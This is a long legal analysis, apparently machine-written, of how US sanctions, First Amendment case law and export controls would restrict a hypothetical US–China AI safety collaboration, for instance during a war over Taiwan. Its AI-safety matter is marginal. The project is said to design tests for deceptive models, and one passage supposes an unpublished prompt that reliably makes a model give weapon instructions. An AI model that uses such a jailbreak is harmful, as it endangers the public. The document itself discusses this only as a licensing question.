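The campaign has continued since. OFAC has granted businesses more short wind-down periods, including one in its *General License GG* (2026), issued in October. Its *Iran-related Designations* (2026) shows that it was still adding names to the SDN List on November 23. There is no sign that OFAC has restored the academic licenses.

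### How far the comparison with China holds

OFAC could suspend a license for Chinese universities just as abruptly, and university lawyers would probably be just as cautious.

Iran was already under an embargo, so the old ban applied again once OFAC suspended the licenses. China is under no such embargo, so the President would first have to impose new sanctions. An order against the whole Chinese government would come closest to the Iranian situation. It could be worse in one respect, because OFAC would have to write every academic license from scratch.

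OFAC can write licenses quickly when it has prepared. When it blocked VTB on the first day of the Ukraine war, it also issued eight general licenses for matters such as energy payments, food and medicine, but none for academic research. OFAC issued General License G, which covers academic exchange with Iran, almost nineteen years after the embargo began. Venezuelan academics waited far less time for a license, so long delays are not inevitable. Still, universities would be wise to send OFAC a draft license before a crisis.

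Roughly one AI paper in 25 or 30 is estimated to have authors in both the US and China, or about 4,000 joint papers a year. If an order covered most Chinese universities, OFAC could not sensibly judge those papers one application at a time. It would have to issue a general license for publishing or accept that most of the work would stop.

The wording of such a license would matter as much as how quickly OFAC issued it. If OFAC copied General License G for China, the license would allow history courses and student exchanges but not the joint project, because of its limits on advanced research, software and technology. A useful license for AI safety would have to specify the permitted work, such as designing tests for deceptive behavior and exchanging the results, and whether it covered code.

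### Official business and international organizations

Many sanctions programs have a general license that allows the US government's "employees, grantees, or contractors" to conduct its official business. Presidents often write a similar exception into the executive order imposing the sanctions. In December 2022, OFAC made these licenses, and others for international organizations and nongovernmental groups, more uniform across its programs.

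None of the Iran licenses that OFAC suspended in August and September was for official business. On September 24, a month after the academic suspension, US and Iranian negotiators were in New York discussing a phased end to the war, according to The Straits Times' *US and Iran discuss phased deal to reopen Hormuz* (2026). Official contact can therefore continue while the US government cuts off academic contact.

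Even if the President blocked the whole Chinese government, the US–China AI dialogue and the channel for reporting AI incidents could legally continue under the usual exception for US government employees, grantees and contractors. US officials could question scientists from a blocked institute about a dangerous model and tell them how to fix it. The exception might not cover outside experts, such as a company engineer who attended as a volunteer, but the government could solve that by hiring them for the talks.

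The word "grantees" gives the joint project only limited help, because the federal grant to the US researcher's laboratory does not make everything the laboratory does government business. A private foundation is paying the Beijing partner's computing costs. The researcher would have a stronger case if a federal agency had commissioned the study and named the Chinese institute in the grant.

The license for international organizations usually covers the United Nations and its agencies, several development banks and the Red Cross. It would cover talks run by the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency that works on AI standards, but not a summit hosted by Singapore's government or the work of the International Organization for Standardization, which is a private body. It might not cover an American who serves without pay on the UN's scientific panel on AI, because that person may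 not be an employee, grantee or contractor of the UN.

Private dialogues might fit the license for nongovernmental groups, which normally covers peacebuilding and conflict prevention. A Track II meeting on keeping AI out of nuclear command would have a good case for qualifying, but a workshop on debugging an institute's tests would not. Even with one of these licenses, participants could need separate permission under export controls or, in a declared war, under the 1917 Act.

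## Constitutional limits on punishing speech with a sanctioned person

A US researcher whose work with a blocked institute is not covered by an exemption or license can still invoke the First Amendment's protection of speech, which overrides any conflicting statute or executive order. Since 2021, several groups of Americans have used it successfully against US sanctions on the International Criminal Court (ICC), which prosecutes war crimes and genocide. Most were lawyers and human rights advocates who wanted to help the court's prosecutors. An AI researcher who wanted to help a Chinese laboratory during a war would have a harder case, because the closest Supreme Court precedent favors the government.

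### How judges test a ban on services

A ban on "services" mostly restricts conduct, such as repairing a server or moving money. When the service is advice or teaching, the ban restricts speech, and a judge first asks whether the ban depends on what the speaker says. If it does, it is "content-based" and must survive strict scrutiny, which few restrictions do. The government must prove that the ban serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored, meaning that it stops only the speech the government needs to stop. A ban whose purpose is unrelated to content faces intermediate scrutiny, under which it must serve an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary.

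Courts have upheld embargoes on money under the easier test, including the Treasury's controls on Chinese publications in *Teague*. In 2008 a federal appeals court in Washington also upheld limits on American study programs in Cuba, which professors and students had challenged as a violation of academic freedom. In a war over Taiwan, government lawyers would likewise describe sanctions on China as a means of denying an enemy money and technology.

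### Expert training for terrorist groups

*Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) concerned a law that makes it a crime to give "material support" to a foreign terrorist organization, including training, expert advice and services. The Humanitarian Law Project, a US human rights group, wanted to give the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK), which was fighting the Turkish government, nonviolent training in how to use international law and petition the United Nations.

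The Supreme Court upheld the law by six votes to three. Chief Justice Roberts accepted that it restricted speech based on its content, because the plaintiffs could talk to the PKK but could not teach it a "specific skill" or give it advice based on specialized knowledge. But he reasoned that help with peaceful work frees a group's money and people for violence, and lends it legitimacy that makes recruiting and fundraising easier. He added that American help to the PKK could damage relations with Turkey, an ally. He relied on findings by Congress and a sworn statement from a State Department official.

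The law applied only to speech directed by a group or coordinated with it. Americans acting independently could still praise the PKK, argue its case in public and publish whatever they liked about it. Roberts wrote that the Court was not suggesting that a ban on independent speech would be constitutional.

Justice Breyer, writing for the three dissenters, saw no evidence that lessons in petitioning the United Nations would free resources for bombs. He thought the argument about legitimacy had no clear limit, since independent praise also lends a group legitimacy. He would have allowed a conviction for such speech only if the speaker knew or intended that it would help the group's terrorism.

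Roberts answered that, on the dissent's reasoning, the government could not have stopped Americans from training Japan's government in international dispute resolution during the Second World War. The remark was not essential to the decision, so it does not bind lower courts, but government lawyers would quote it in a case about China.

### The International Criminal Court cases

President Trump used IEEPA to authorize sanctions on ICC officials in 2020 and again in 2025 over investigations of personnel from the US and allies such as Israel. Both orders contain the usual ban on "funds, goods, or services," and an order against a Chinese institute would probably repeat it.

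*Open Society Justice Initiative v. Trump* was the first of these cases. Four law professors and a public interest law center wanted to meet the court's prosecutors, train them, do research for them and file briefs supporting them. In 2021 Judge Katherine Polk Failla in New York found that the 2020 order restricted the plaintiffs' speech only when it benefited a blocked official, which made the restriction content-based. She also found the restriction too broad, because it covered help with any case, including those unrelated to Americans or their allies. Her preliminary injunction, a temporary order while the case continued, protected only the plaintiffs. The government did not appeal, and the case ended after President Biden revoked the 2020 order.

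Two US human rights advocates stopped all work with the ICC when the second order came out, then sued in the U.S. District Court for the District of Maine (*Smith v. Trump*, 2025). Matthew Smith had given prosecutors evidence of crimes against the Rohingya people of Myanmar, and Akila Radhakrishnan had advised them on violence against women in Afghanistan. Judge Nancy Torresen granted a preliminary injunction on July 18, 2025. She did not decide whether the ban was content-based, because she thought it would fail even intermediate scrutiny. The government had not explained how help with a case about Myanmar could harm its interest in protecting Americans and Israelis.

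The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Media mischaracterized federal court decision on ICC sanctions* points out that Torresen's injunction covered only two people and only their "speech-based services." It left every sanctioned official on the list, although some news reports suggested that Torresen had blocked the sanctions themselves. The case is still in the trial court, which refused to dismiss it in September 2026, according to *Court Denies Trump Administration’s Bid to Dismiss Case Challenging ICC Sanctions* (2026), a statement from the ACLU, which represents the plaintiffs.

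Twelve days after the Maine ruling, Judge Jesse Furman issued the first permanent injunction, in *Rona v. Trump* (Furman, 2025). Gabor Rona, one of the professors in the 2021 case, wanted to file briefs, write articles and place students in jobs at the prosecutor's office. Lisa Davis, another law professor, had trained the office's investigators and helped write its policies. She had withdrawn a publication for fear of prosecution. Furman applied strict scrutiny because, under *Holder*, a ban that depends on the function or purpose of speech is content-based. He distinguished the two embargo cases, *Teague* and the Cuba case, because they concerned content-neutral limits on currency.

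The government had argued that broad sanctions create leverage over the prosecutor. Furman replied that this reasoning would put no limit on the speech a President could ban. It would even justify banning help with ICC investigations that Washington had supported, such as the one in Ukraine. The government also offered no evidence in *Rona* comparable to what it had submitted in *Holder*. Furman rejected the idea that the professors could simply apply to OFAC for a license. Having to get official permission before speaking is a "prior restraint," which is unconstitutional unless clear standards bind the officials who decide. A presumption of denial like the one OFAC adopted for Iran would strengthen the prior-restraint argument.

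Furman's order protects only Rona and Davis, and only for the activities they described. In the case, the government also read the exemption for informational materials narrowly, arguing that it covers works "widely circulated in a standardized format" but not "bespoke" ones. Its lawyers conceded that the sanctions order might prohibit a brief written at the prosecutor's request and in coordination with him. Under the government's reading of the exemption, a safety test that a US researcher designed for one Beijing institute would not be exempt, even once it was finished.

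### A ruling for all Americans

Two advocacy groups, Democracy for the Arab World Now (DAWN) and the Taxpayer Alliance Against Genocide, sued in July 2026 along with two individuals. They had stopped sending submissions to the ICC and exchanging information with sanctioned people, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Democracy for the Arab World Now, Inc. v. Trump* (2026). While the case was pending, the administration extended the sanctions from individual officials to the ICC itself. Furman granted a preliminary injunction on October 13 but refused to hold the 2025 order "facially unconstitutional," meaning invalid in general and not just for these plaintiffs (The Jerusalem Post's *US judge bars sanctions on human rights orgs for working with ICC*).

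On November 23, Furman made the injunction permanent and broadened it. According to *Why a Case Against ICC Sanctions Is a Major Victory for Palestine* (Hurowitz, 2026), this was the first ruling against these sanctions to protect all Americans. It covers sharing evidence with the ICC and sharing information with three sanctioned Palestinian human rights groups and Francesca Albanese, the United Nations expert.

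That wider protection may not last. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court held that federal judges probably lack the power to issue injunctions broader than the plaintiffs need. The Court left open whether judges can set aside an agency's regulations for everyone under the Administrative Procedure Act. The government normally has 60 days to appeal a judgment like Furman's, and it has an obvious argument that this one is too broad.

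A fourth group of plaintiffs, made up of Human Rights Watch and three other organizations, went further. They sued in August 2026 and asked the court to suspend all the ICC sanctions while their case continues, according to the Center for Constitutional Rights' *American Friends Service Committee, et al. v. Trump, et al* (2026). They also argue that the national emergency behind the sanctions has no basis in fact, an argument that would be hopeless during a war with China.

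Scholars have been able to hold events with sanctioned speakers without a court ruling. OFAC conceded by letter to the organizers of the Beirut conference before a judge ruled on their suit. The Knight Institute's *The ICC Sanctions and the Exchange of Ideas Across Borders* recounts that the Middle East Studies Association never had to sue over its event with Albanese, because a letter to the Treasury was enough. A letter from OFAC is weaker protection than a judgment, because the Treasury can change its mind. In *Rona* the government cited the Beirut letter as evidence that sanctions do not restrict protected speech. Furman replied that the letter was older than the 2025 order and did not deal with professional advice.

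### Foreigners abroad

The Albanese case tested whether a sanctioned foreigner has free-speech rights. Albanese, an Italian citizen living in Tunisia, had urged the International Criminal Court to prosecute Israeli officials and American executives. The United Nations would not let her sue, so her husband and daughter sued to lift the freeze on the family's Washington apartment and the ban on entering the United States.

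On May 13, 2026, a federal judge in Washington suspended the sanctions on Albanese while the case continued. The judge held that the First Amendment protected her because of her ties to the United States, including the apartment and a daughter who is a US citizen, according to Global Sanctions' *US Court grants temporary injunction blocking US ICC sanctions on Francesca Albanese* (2026). The order covered only one sanctioned person, but it went further than the earlier rulings because it suspended the sanctions themselves, so any American could deal with her.

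The order was fully in force for only nine days before the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit partly suspended it on May 22. On June 15, in *Cali v. Trump* (2026), the court let the government enforce the sanctions until it decides the appeal, as long as the government respected two licenses, one for the apartment and one for Albanese's care of her daughter. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by one colleague, wrote that the First Amendment does not protect what foreigners say abroad. The third judge did not join that statement, and the court has yet to rule on the appeal. But Katsas could cite Supreme Court decisions from 2020 and 2025 in support of his view.

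If the appeals court adopts that view, a sanctioned partner institute in Beijing could not bring a free-speech claim in a US court. The institute could still argue that OFAC had exceeded its powers or lacked evidence, as Xiaomi did. If it had property in the United States, it could also claim a right to due process. A declaration of war would weaken that claim, because the precedent Katsas cited on taking foreigners' property involved an "alien friend," a citizen of a country at peace with the United States.

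Americans have their own right to speak and, since *Lamont*, a right to receive foreign publications, so the US researcher does not need to rely on the partner's rights. The right to hear a foreigner in person is weaker. In *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972), American professors wanted to hear a Belgian Marxist whom the government had refused a visa, and the Supreme Court held that any legitimate reason for the refusal was enough. A Chinese citizen working in a California laboratory is in a better position than the Beijing partner, because Katsas's reasoning applies only to foreigners outside the country.

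### Helping a court and helping a laboratory

Judges have been especially protective of legal work. In November 2026 a federal judge let Florida enforce its "terrorist" designation of the Council on American-Islamic Relations, a Muslim civil rights group, but barred prosecutors from punishing anyone for giving the group legal services. In the judge's view, the state had "no meaningful interest" in denying the group a lawyer, according to a notice included with the ACLU's *Court Agrees Trump Administration’s ICC Sanctions Likely Violate Advocates’ First Amendment Rights*.

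Technical help connects speech to danger much more directly than the speech in the ICC cases did. A legal brief has an effect only if it persuades a judge, and the other side can answer it. But if the US researcher fixes a fault in the Beijing institute's testing software, the institute can use the software that evening without anyone having to be persuaded, and so can a military laboratory it shares the code with.

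The First Amendment would protect some of the joint project's six acts more than others. Paying for the partner's computing is not meaningfully speech. Code is partly speech, but in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) a federal appeals court upheld a ban on posting a program that unlocked DVDs because the law targeted what the program did, not what it expressed. The government would make the same argument about model weights and would probably win. Conversations, drafts of the joint paper and a technical discussion in Singapore are much closer to the speech in *Rona*, and a judge would probably apply strict scrutiny to a ban on them. The ban could still survive, since the plaintiffs in *Holder* lost under a demanding test and Judge Castel rejected Virgil Griffith's free-speech defense for his talk in Pyongyang.

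### How much judges would defer in a war

Courts have not always deferred to the government in wartime. In 1971, during the Vietnam War, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the war. Publishing technical secrets has had less protection. In 1979 a federal judge temporarily barred the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, though its author had relied largely on public sources. The government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere. Publishing the joint project's results on pathogens would likewise probably get less protection than publishing its results on deceptive models.

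In a war over Taiwan, the government's best argument would be that the Supreme Court upheld a ban on a less dangerous kind of help in *Holder*. If Congress may stop Americans from teaching a guerrilla group to petition the United Nations, the President should be able to stop them from advising a hostile state's AI laboratory. A laboratory that can detect deception in its models can deploy them sooner, including in weapons. Even purely defensive advice would save its engineers time for other projects. The order would also leave American researchers free to publish independently, which the Court distinguished from coordinated help in 2010.

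Researchers would do better to argue that the order is too broad than to deny the danger. If the President blocked the whole Chinese government, the ban would cover a linguist at a provincial university as well as a weapons designer. The United States has agreed with China on a channel for reporting AI incidents, so it already accepts that some exchanges about AI safety serve American interests, much as it once supported the ICC's work in Ukraine. A narrower order could ban payments, sharing model weights and work on military systems but allow discussion of how models fail. The researchers could also argue that the Court in *Holder* relied on findings by Congress, whereas a new emergency order would rest mainly on the President's own judgment. Congress could weaken that argument by adding findings about research to a law such as the STAND with Taiwan Act.

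The government would probably win if the Beijing institute had military contracts and the US researcher was designing tests for it. The researchers would have a good chance of winning if the institute was civilian and they wanted only to discuss published findings or warn of a dangerous fault. The hardest case to predict is writing a paper together about new tests, because a published paper looks like scholarship but the months of private technical exchange behind it resemble the coordinated advice in *Holder*.

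In a declared war, the government could face an easier test. The 1917 Act bans every letter to an enemy, whatever its subject, so government lawyers could call the ban content-neutral and ask for intermediate scrutiny. Torresen's ruling shows that a ban can fail that test too. But she was judging a five-month-old order, while the wartime ban comes from Congress and follows a rule that courts enforced for centuries. The Supreme Court has never tested the wartime ban against modern free-speech law.

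### Whether relief would come in time

Smith and Radhakrishnan waited 98 days for their injunction, Rona and Davis 106, and DAWN 90. That is quick for a federal court but slow for AI research. Researchers would also need to persuade their universities to let them continue, and a university that depends on federal grants might prefer to wait for a final ruling.

Unless the wider order in DAWN's case survives, other researchers could not rely on a colleague's victory in court. They could cite the reasoning, but a trial judge's opinion does not bind other judges, even in the same court, so each laboratory might have to bring its own case.

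An injunction would still leave researchers at some risk if a higher court later overturned it. The Supreme Court has never settled whether the government may prosecute people for what they did while such an injunction was in force. A researcher who had relied on the judge's order could argue that the violation was not willful. That argument should defeat a criminal charge but not a civil fine.

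## Export controls on sharing technology and code

Export controls already apply to US–Chinese research and do not require a declared war or a national emergency. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, a permanent law, lets the Commerce Department regulate exports of goods, software and technology. BIS, the department's export-control office, does this through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

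The Act exempts BIS from the law under which people normally sue federal agencies, so a university challenging a new rule would have to argue that the rule violated the Constitution or plainly exceeded BIS's authority under the Act.

### The test

Before sending anything technical to China, a researcher has to answer five questions:

1. *Is it subject to the EAR?* The regulations cover items in the United States, US-made items anywhere, and some foreign-made items that contain US parts or depend on US technology. "Items" include software and "technology," meaning information needed to develop, produce or use something. Instructions for training a model can be technology, but an opinion on how governments should regulate models is not.
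2. *Is it controlled?* BIS keeps a list of sensitive items and the countries for which each needs a license. Anything that is subject to the EAR but not on this list is called "EAR99," and most Chinese recipients can have it without a license.
3. *Who will receive it?* A recipient on the Entity List may need a license even for EAR99 items.
4. *What will they use it for?* Any item needs a license if the sender knows that it will help make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or that it is for Chinese military intelligence.
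5. *Does an exclusion apply?* Published information and the results of fundamental research are outside the regulations if they meet certain conditions.

Legally, an exclusion settles the first question, and many academic projects do not have to answer the others. Those answers still matter, because a project can lose its exclusion partway through.

### A Chinese doctoral student in a US laboratory

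Suppose a Chinese doctoral student on a student visa joins the US researcher's laboratory in California, and the researcher opens unpublished source code on a screen that the student can see. BIS treats this as an export of the code to China, known as a "deemed export", even though the code stays in the laboratory. Explaining controlled technology aloud to the student is also a deemed export.

The laboratory needs a license only if it would need one to send the same code to China. It usually would not need one for ordinary AI testing code, but it would for the design of an advanced radar chip.

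BIS goes by a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residence. If the student had since become a Canadian citizen, the export would be to Canada. Showing code to someone with a US green card or asylum is not an export. The deemed-export rule also does not cover compiled programs, so the student could run a controlled program as long as doing so revealed no source code or controlled technology.

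US universities may release some controlled technology to their full-time foreign employees without a license, but not to citizens of countries under a US arms embargo, including China. A university may therefore be able to share a file freely with an Indian postdoc but need a license to share it with a Chinese one.

### Published information

The current regulation, eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, treats software or technology as published once it is "available to the public without restrictions upon its further dissemination." Its examples are subscriptions open to anyone, public libraries, open conferences and websites that anyone can visit. A repository that admits only approved researchers would probably not qualify.

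The exclusion also covers some work before it appears. A researcher may send a manuscript, dataset or algorithm to any of the following, as long as the researcher intends to make the information public if it is accepted:

- co-authors, editors or reviewers, in the United States or abroad
- researchers conducting fundamental research
- the organizers of open conferences

So the US researcher can send drafts of the joint paper to Beijing without an export license, even if every journal later rejects it. BIS's rules are looser here than OFAC's, which would treat the same exchange with a blocked institute as an illegal service unless it was licensed. Some encryption software and certain files for making firearms remain subject to export controls even after publication.

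### Fundamental research

The exclusion for fundamental research has three conditions, set out in BIS's *"Technology" or "software" that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*:

- The research is in science, engineering or mathematics, and researchers ordinarily publish such results and share them broadly. They must not have accepted restrictions "for proprietary or national security reasons."
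- The technology or software arises during the research or results from it.
- The researchers intend to publish it and are free to do so without restriction.

Research can count as fundamental without being accepted by a journal, according to BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs*. The researcher also does not have to work at a university. An older version of the regulation, which COGR's *Overview of ITAR Regulations Handout from February 2001 Session* (2001) reproduces, said that university research would "normally" count as fundamental. The current version, from 2016, contains no such presumption for universities.

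A sponsor may check a paper for patentable inventions, if this delays publication only temporarily, and for confidential information the sponsor supplied. The exclusion does not cover results that the sponsor has a right to block for other reasons. If the foundation's grant agreement let it veto any results about pathogens, the researchers would not be free to publish those results, so the exclusion would not cover them even if the foundation never used its veto. The exclusion would apply again once the foundation gave up that right.

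Researchers can also lose the exclusion by deciding to keep a result private, which makes it subject to the EAR. Suppose the team finds a prompt that reliably makes a widely used model give instructions for a weapon, and decides not to publish it. The US researcher may then need a license to share the prompt with a Chinese colleague who could help fix the model. This is awkward for safety research, but the exclusion exists because controlling results that everyone will soon read achieves little, and that reason doesn't cover a secret that would give one laboratory an advantage.

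The exclusion covers the results of research, but not everything used to produce them. If a US company lends the laboratory an unreleased model in confidence, the exclusion covers the published findings but not the model's weights. Stony Brook University's *Fundamental Research* warns staff of the same limit for equipment and proprietary information.

Research can still qualify for the exclusion if the government funds it or if its contract includes a general reminder to obey export law. A contract that bars foreigners from the work imposes a specific security control, and research under it qualifies only if the researchers have complied with that control and are free to publish.

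### The Roth case

John Reece Roth, a professor of electrical engineering at the University of Tennessee, went to prison after ignoring such a contract. *United States v. Roth* (Sixth Circuit, 2011) recounts the case. He consulted on an Air Force project that used plasma, an electrically charged gas, to control the flight of small military drones. The contract barred foreign nationals, but Roth brought in Xin Dai, a Chinese graduate student. Dai was originally supposed to work at the university without seeing controlled data, but eventually gained access to the project's weekly reports. An Iranian student also had access to a test device.

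Roth told the university's export control officer that the research was already in the public domain. The officer concluded that the data was controlled and warned him not to take any of it to China. Roth flew there to lecture in May 2006, carrying a printed report, a flash drive and a laptop with project files. Nobody opened the electronic files during the trip, but Roth had Dai send him a paper containing project data through a Chinese professor's email address.

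In September 2008 a jury convicted Roth of conspiracy, wire fraud and 15 counts of illegal export. The judge sentenced him to 48 months in prison, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Retired University Professor Sentenced to Four Years in Prison*. The appeals court upheld the convictions, holding that prosecutors had to prove Roth knew his conduct was unlawful, but not that he knew the items were on the government's list of military goods. Roth argued that the project would first test its devices on a commercially available aircraft, but the court answered that the controls apply at every stage of research whose final goal is a military drone.

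Roth's case arose under the Arms Export Control Act, which covers military items and which the State Department administers, so it is not a direct guide to civilian AI research under the EAR. But a test built specifically for a military AI system could fall under the arms rules, and the State Department's policy is to refuse licenses for China. Roth had also received clear warnings, which put him in a very different position from a researcher who misclassified code in good faith.

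### Code, test results, chip designs and model weights

Most unpublished code for testing AI models is EAR99. But since 2022 BIS has controlled some software for creating or delivering "intrusion software," and a test of whether a model can break into computers might include such hacking tools.

Test results often pose no export-control problem. A table showing how often a model lies is at most EAR99. But a model transcript containing a working method for producing a dangerous pathogen could be controlled technology, unless the method is already public.

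*Chip designs* are the most tightly controlled of the four. BIS introduced its main controls on advanced AI chips in October 2022 and expanded them a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Sending unpublished designs for such chips to China requires a license. BIS exempted deemed exports from the license requirement it created for AI-chip technology, so a Chinese engineer in California could keep working on some designs that the employer would need a license to email to Beijing.

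BIS controlled model weights on paper for less than two years. In January 2025, days before President Biden left office, it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which covered the weights of "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models," according to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. It applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations whose developers had not published the weights. Companies were due to comply from May 15, 2025, but on May 13 BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025).

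The law firm Pillsbury observed that the rule remained in the regulations and companies had to decide for themselves how much risk to take. BIS removed the weights control on November 19, 2026, and now has no control specific to weights. But unpublished weights are still subject to the EAR, so sending them to a listed institute or for use in a weapons program requires a license. Weights that anyone can download count as published and are not subject to the EAR.

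### What an Entity Listing forbids

A committee of officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, and sometimes the Treasury, decides who goes on the Entity List. It adds names by majority vote but removes them only by unanimous vote, so a single department can keep an institute on the list.

In January 2025 the committee added Zhipu AI and nine related companies to the Entity List. The Federal Register notice (2025) said that they advanced China's military modernization through AI research. The committee added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence in March. BIS's *Additions to the Entity List* (2025) says the committee found that the academy had sought US items to support military modernization and had developed large AI models and chips "for defense purposes." Export Compliance Daily's *Chinese AI Academy Asks to Be Removed From Entity List* (2025) reported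 that the academy objected and asked BIS to remove it. There is no sign that BIS has removed Zhipu or the academy.

Both listings require a license for every item subject to the EAR, and BIS presumes it will refuse applications. The academy's listing also covers certain foreign-made items produced with US technology, which matters more for chips than for research papers.

Published information and fundamental research are not subject to the EAR, so the listings do not restrict them. BIS confirms that a collaboration limited to fundamental research "cannot be subject to the Entity List's licensing requirements." A US researcher may also download Zhipu's open models or speak at the academy's public events.

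The listings matter when researchers exchange technical information privately. The US researcher would need a license to debug confidential code for the academy and send back the corrected version, even though the code is EAR99. In 2013 the University of Massachusetts at Lowell accepted a $100,000 fine, which BIS suspended, for sending EAR99 atmospheric research equipment without a license to Pakistan's space agency, which was on the Entity List.

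A confidential safety warning could raise the same problem. If a US researcher found a dangerous fault in one of Zhipu's models and wanted to warn the company before anyone could exploit it, sharing the technical details might require a license unless the researcher planned to publish them. After BIS listed the telecoms company Huawei in 2019, it temporarily authorized the disclosure of security vulnerabilities to the company. It later allowed US companies to share some technology with listed bodies while developing international technical standards. BIS could similarly authorize researchers to report dangerous faults in AI models.

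Even a weaker measure, the Commerce Department's Unverified List, can discourage cooperation. It names recipients whose use of US goods officials have been unable to check. A listing adds paperwork and removes some license exceptions. In April 2019 the department added several Chinese universities, including Renmin and Tongji. In ChinaFile's *The U.S. Recently Erected a New Hurdle to U.S.-China Academic Cooperation* (2019), the law professor Julian Ku did not expect cooperation to stop at once but thought US universities would begin to "think twice" about Chinese partners.

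### Companies that listed bodies own

A listing ordinarily covers only the legal entities that BIS names, so the committee listed Zhipu's related companies one by one. It added six subsidiaries of the server maker Inspur in March 2025, two years after listing the parent.

The affiliates rule of September 2025 was meant to close this gap. It automatically applied listings to any company at least half owned by listed bodies, similar to OFAC's 50 percent rule for blocked persons. The rule applied for about six weeks before BIS suspended it for a year during trade talks with China. BIS extended the suspension to January 10, 2027, in *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). China also extended its suspension of export controls on 16 US entities, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026).

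If BIS does nothing before that date, the rule will take effect again. A start-up founded and still mostly owned by a listed institute would then need the same licenses as the institute. The rule would affect public universities less because they have no shareholders.

### Remote access to computing

BIS decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that renting out computing power is not an export. A Chinese company could therefore use a Malaysian data center to access advanced chips that it could not have imported. In November 2026, BIS restricted this practice through *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

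Under the new rule, anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips needs a license if they know the chips are for a data center that will supply "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, BIS's measure of chip power. One Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, has about 15,800 units, so it would take about 760 H100s to reach the threshold. BIS counts linked data centers together, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Data centers that already supplied this much computing power to such companies have 90 days to obtain a license. BIS will judge applications case by case.

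A small safety study would use far fewer than 760 chips, and the rule puts the duty on chip suppliers and data centers, not researchers. But it could still make chips harder for the joint project to rent. A data center close to the threshold might turn the Beijing institute away. One in Singapore might have fewer chips to rent out, because the rule requires a license to send advanced chips there unless they are for a US-based company.

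BIS has also said that letting a foreigner use software on a US server is not an export if the person cannot download it and receives no code or controlled technology. The law firm Wiley explains this position in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) and concludes that the new rule narrows it without entirely reversing it. In some cases, the US laboratory could therefore keep an unreleased model on its own server and let the Beijing partner send it questions instead of sharing the weights. That would avoid most export problems, but giving the institute access to the server would be an illegal service if OFAC had blocked it.

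### Help that involves no export

Most export rules apply only when an item moves or someone releases technology, but one group of rules restricts what US persons do. US persons may not knowingly support work on weapons of mass destruction or Chinese military intelligence without a license, even if they use no US technology. Since October 2022, they have also needed a license for certain work that helps factories in China make the most advanced chips.

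"Support" includes performing a service, so advice alone can count. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) lists a May 2025 BIS policy statement on chips used to train AI models, issued when BIS announced that it would withdraw the AI Diffusion Rule. The statement warned that US persons might need a license to support the training of models for Chinese military intelligence or weapons programs. A US researcher could violate these rules just by telling engineers from such a program how to make their model more reliable. Planning to publish the method later might not help, because the exclusions cover information and software, while these rules restrict the person's assistance.

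As under sanctions rules, a Chinese doctoral student in California counts as a US person here and must obey the rules on support.

### Penalties

A willful violation of the EAR carries up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine, the same maximum penalties as under IEEPA. BIS can also impose a civil fine of up to $374,474 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, without proving that the person knew the rules. The government normally has five years to bring a case, because Congress extended the limit to ten years only for sanctions.

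BIS can also deny a person's export privileges, which could harm a working scientist more than a fine. Someone under a denial order may not take part in any transaction subject to the EAR, which could prevent them from shipping equipment, receiving US software abroad or sharing confidential code with a foreign colleague.

### The joint project under today's rules

The table assumes that the institute does no military or weapons work and that the project involves no controlled encryption software. "Withheld" work includes anything the team has decided not to publish, anything a sponsor may block, and any model a company has supplied in confidence.

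| Act | Work the team will publish | Withheld work, institute not listed | Withheld work, institute on the Entity List |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email and video | No license | License for controlled technology only | License for any technology subject to the EAR |
| Unpublished code and results | No license | Usually no license | License, probably refused |
| Model weights | No license | Usually no license | License, probably refused |
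| Joint paper | No license | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Computing costs | Payment is not an export | Payment is not an export | Payment is not an export |
| Meeting in Singapore | No license | License for controlled technology only | License for any technology subject to the EAR |

Explaining controlled technology to a Chinese citizen in Singapore counts as sending it to China, so holding the meeting there does not avoid the rules. Taking a laptop abroad also exports any unpublished software on it, even if no one opens the files. Exporting EAR99 software seldom requires a license, but the researcher should check before traveling.

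The team could keep most of the project outside the EAR by agreeing in writing, before work starts, that everyone is free to publish and that the team will release its code and weights. But the researchers should not publish the most dangerous material, such as a working method for making a pathogen, just to avoid applying for a license. They would do better to keep that part of the study in the United States.

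### What a war could change without Congress

The quickest step would be to add more names to the Entity List. By June 2026 an interagency committee had approved listing the AI developer DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other Chinese firms. The Trump administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). A war would remove that reason for waiting. The committee could then list more research bodies, as it has already done with the Chinese Academy of Sciences' National Time Service Center, citing its work on military space and quantum technology.

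BIS could also require a license for everything on its control list that goes to China, whoever receives it. It did this to Russia in 2022, adding the requirement for most of the list on February 24, the day Russia invaded Ukraine, and for the rest on April 8. It exempted deemed exports, so US laboratories did not need new licenses for their Russian staff. It might be less lenient with China, because far more Chinese citizens work in US AI laboratories. If it applied a similar rule to EAR99 software and to deemed exports, the US researcher would need a license to show unpublished testing code to a Chinese student unless the team planned to publish the code.

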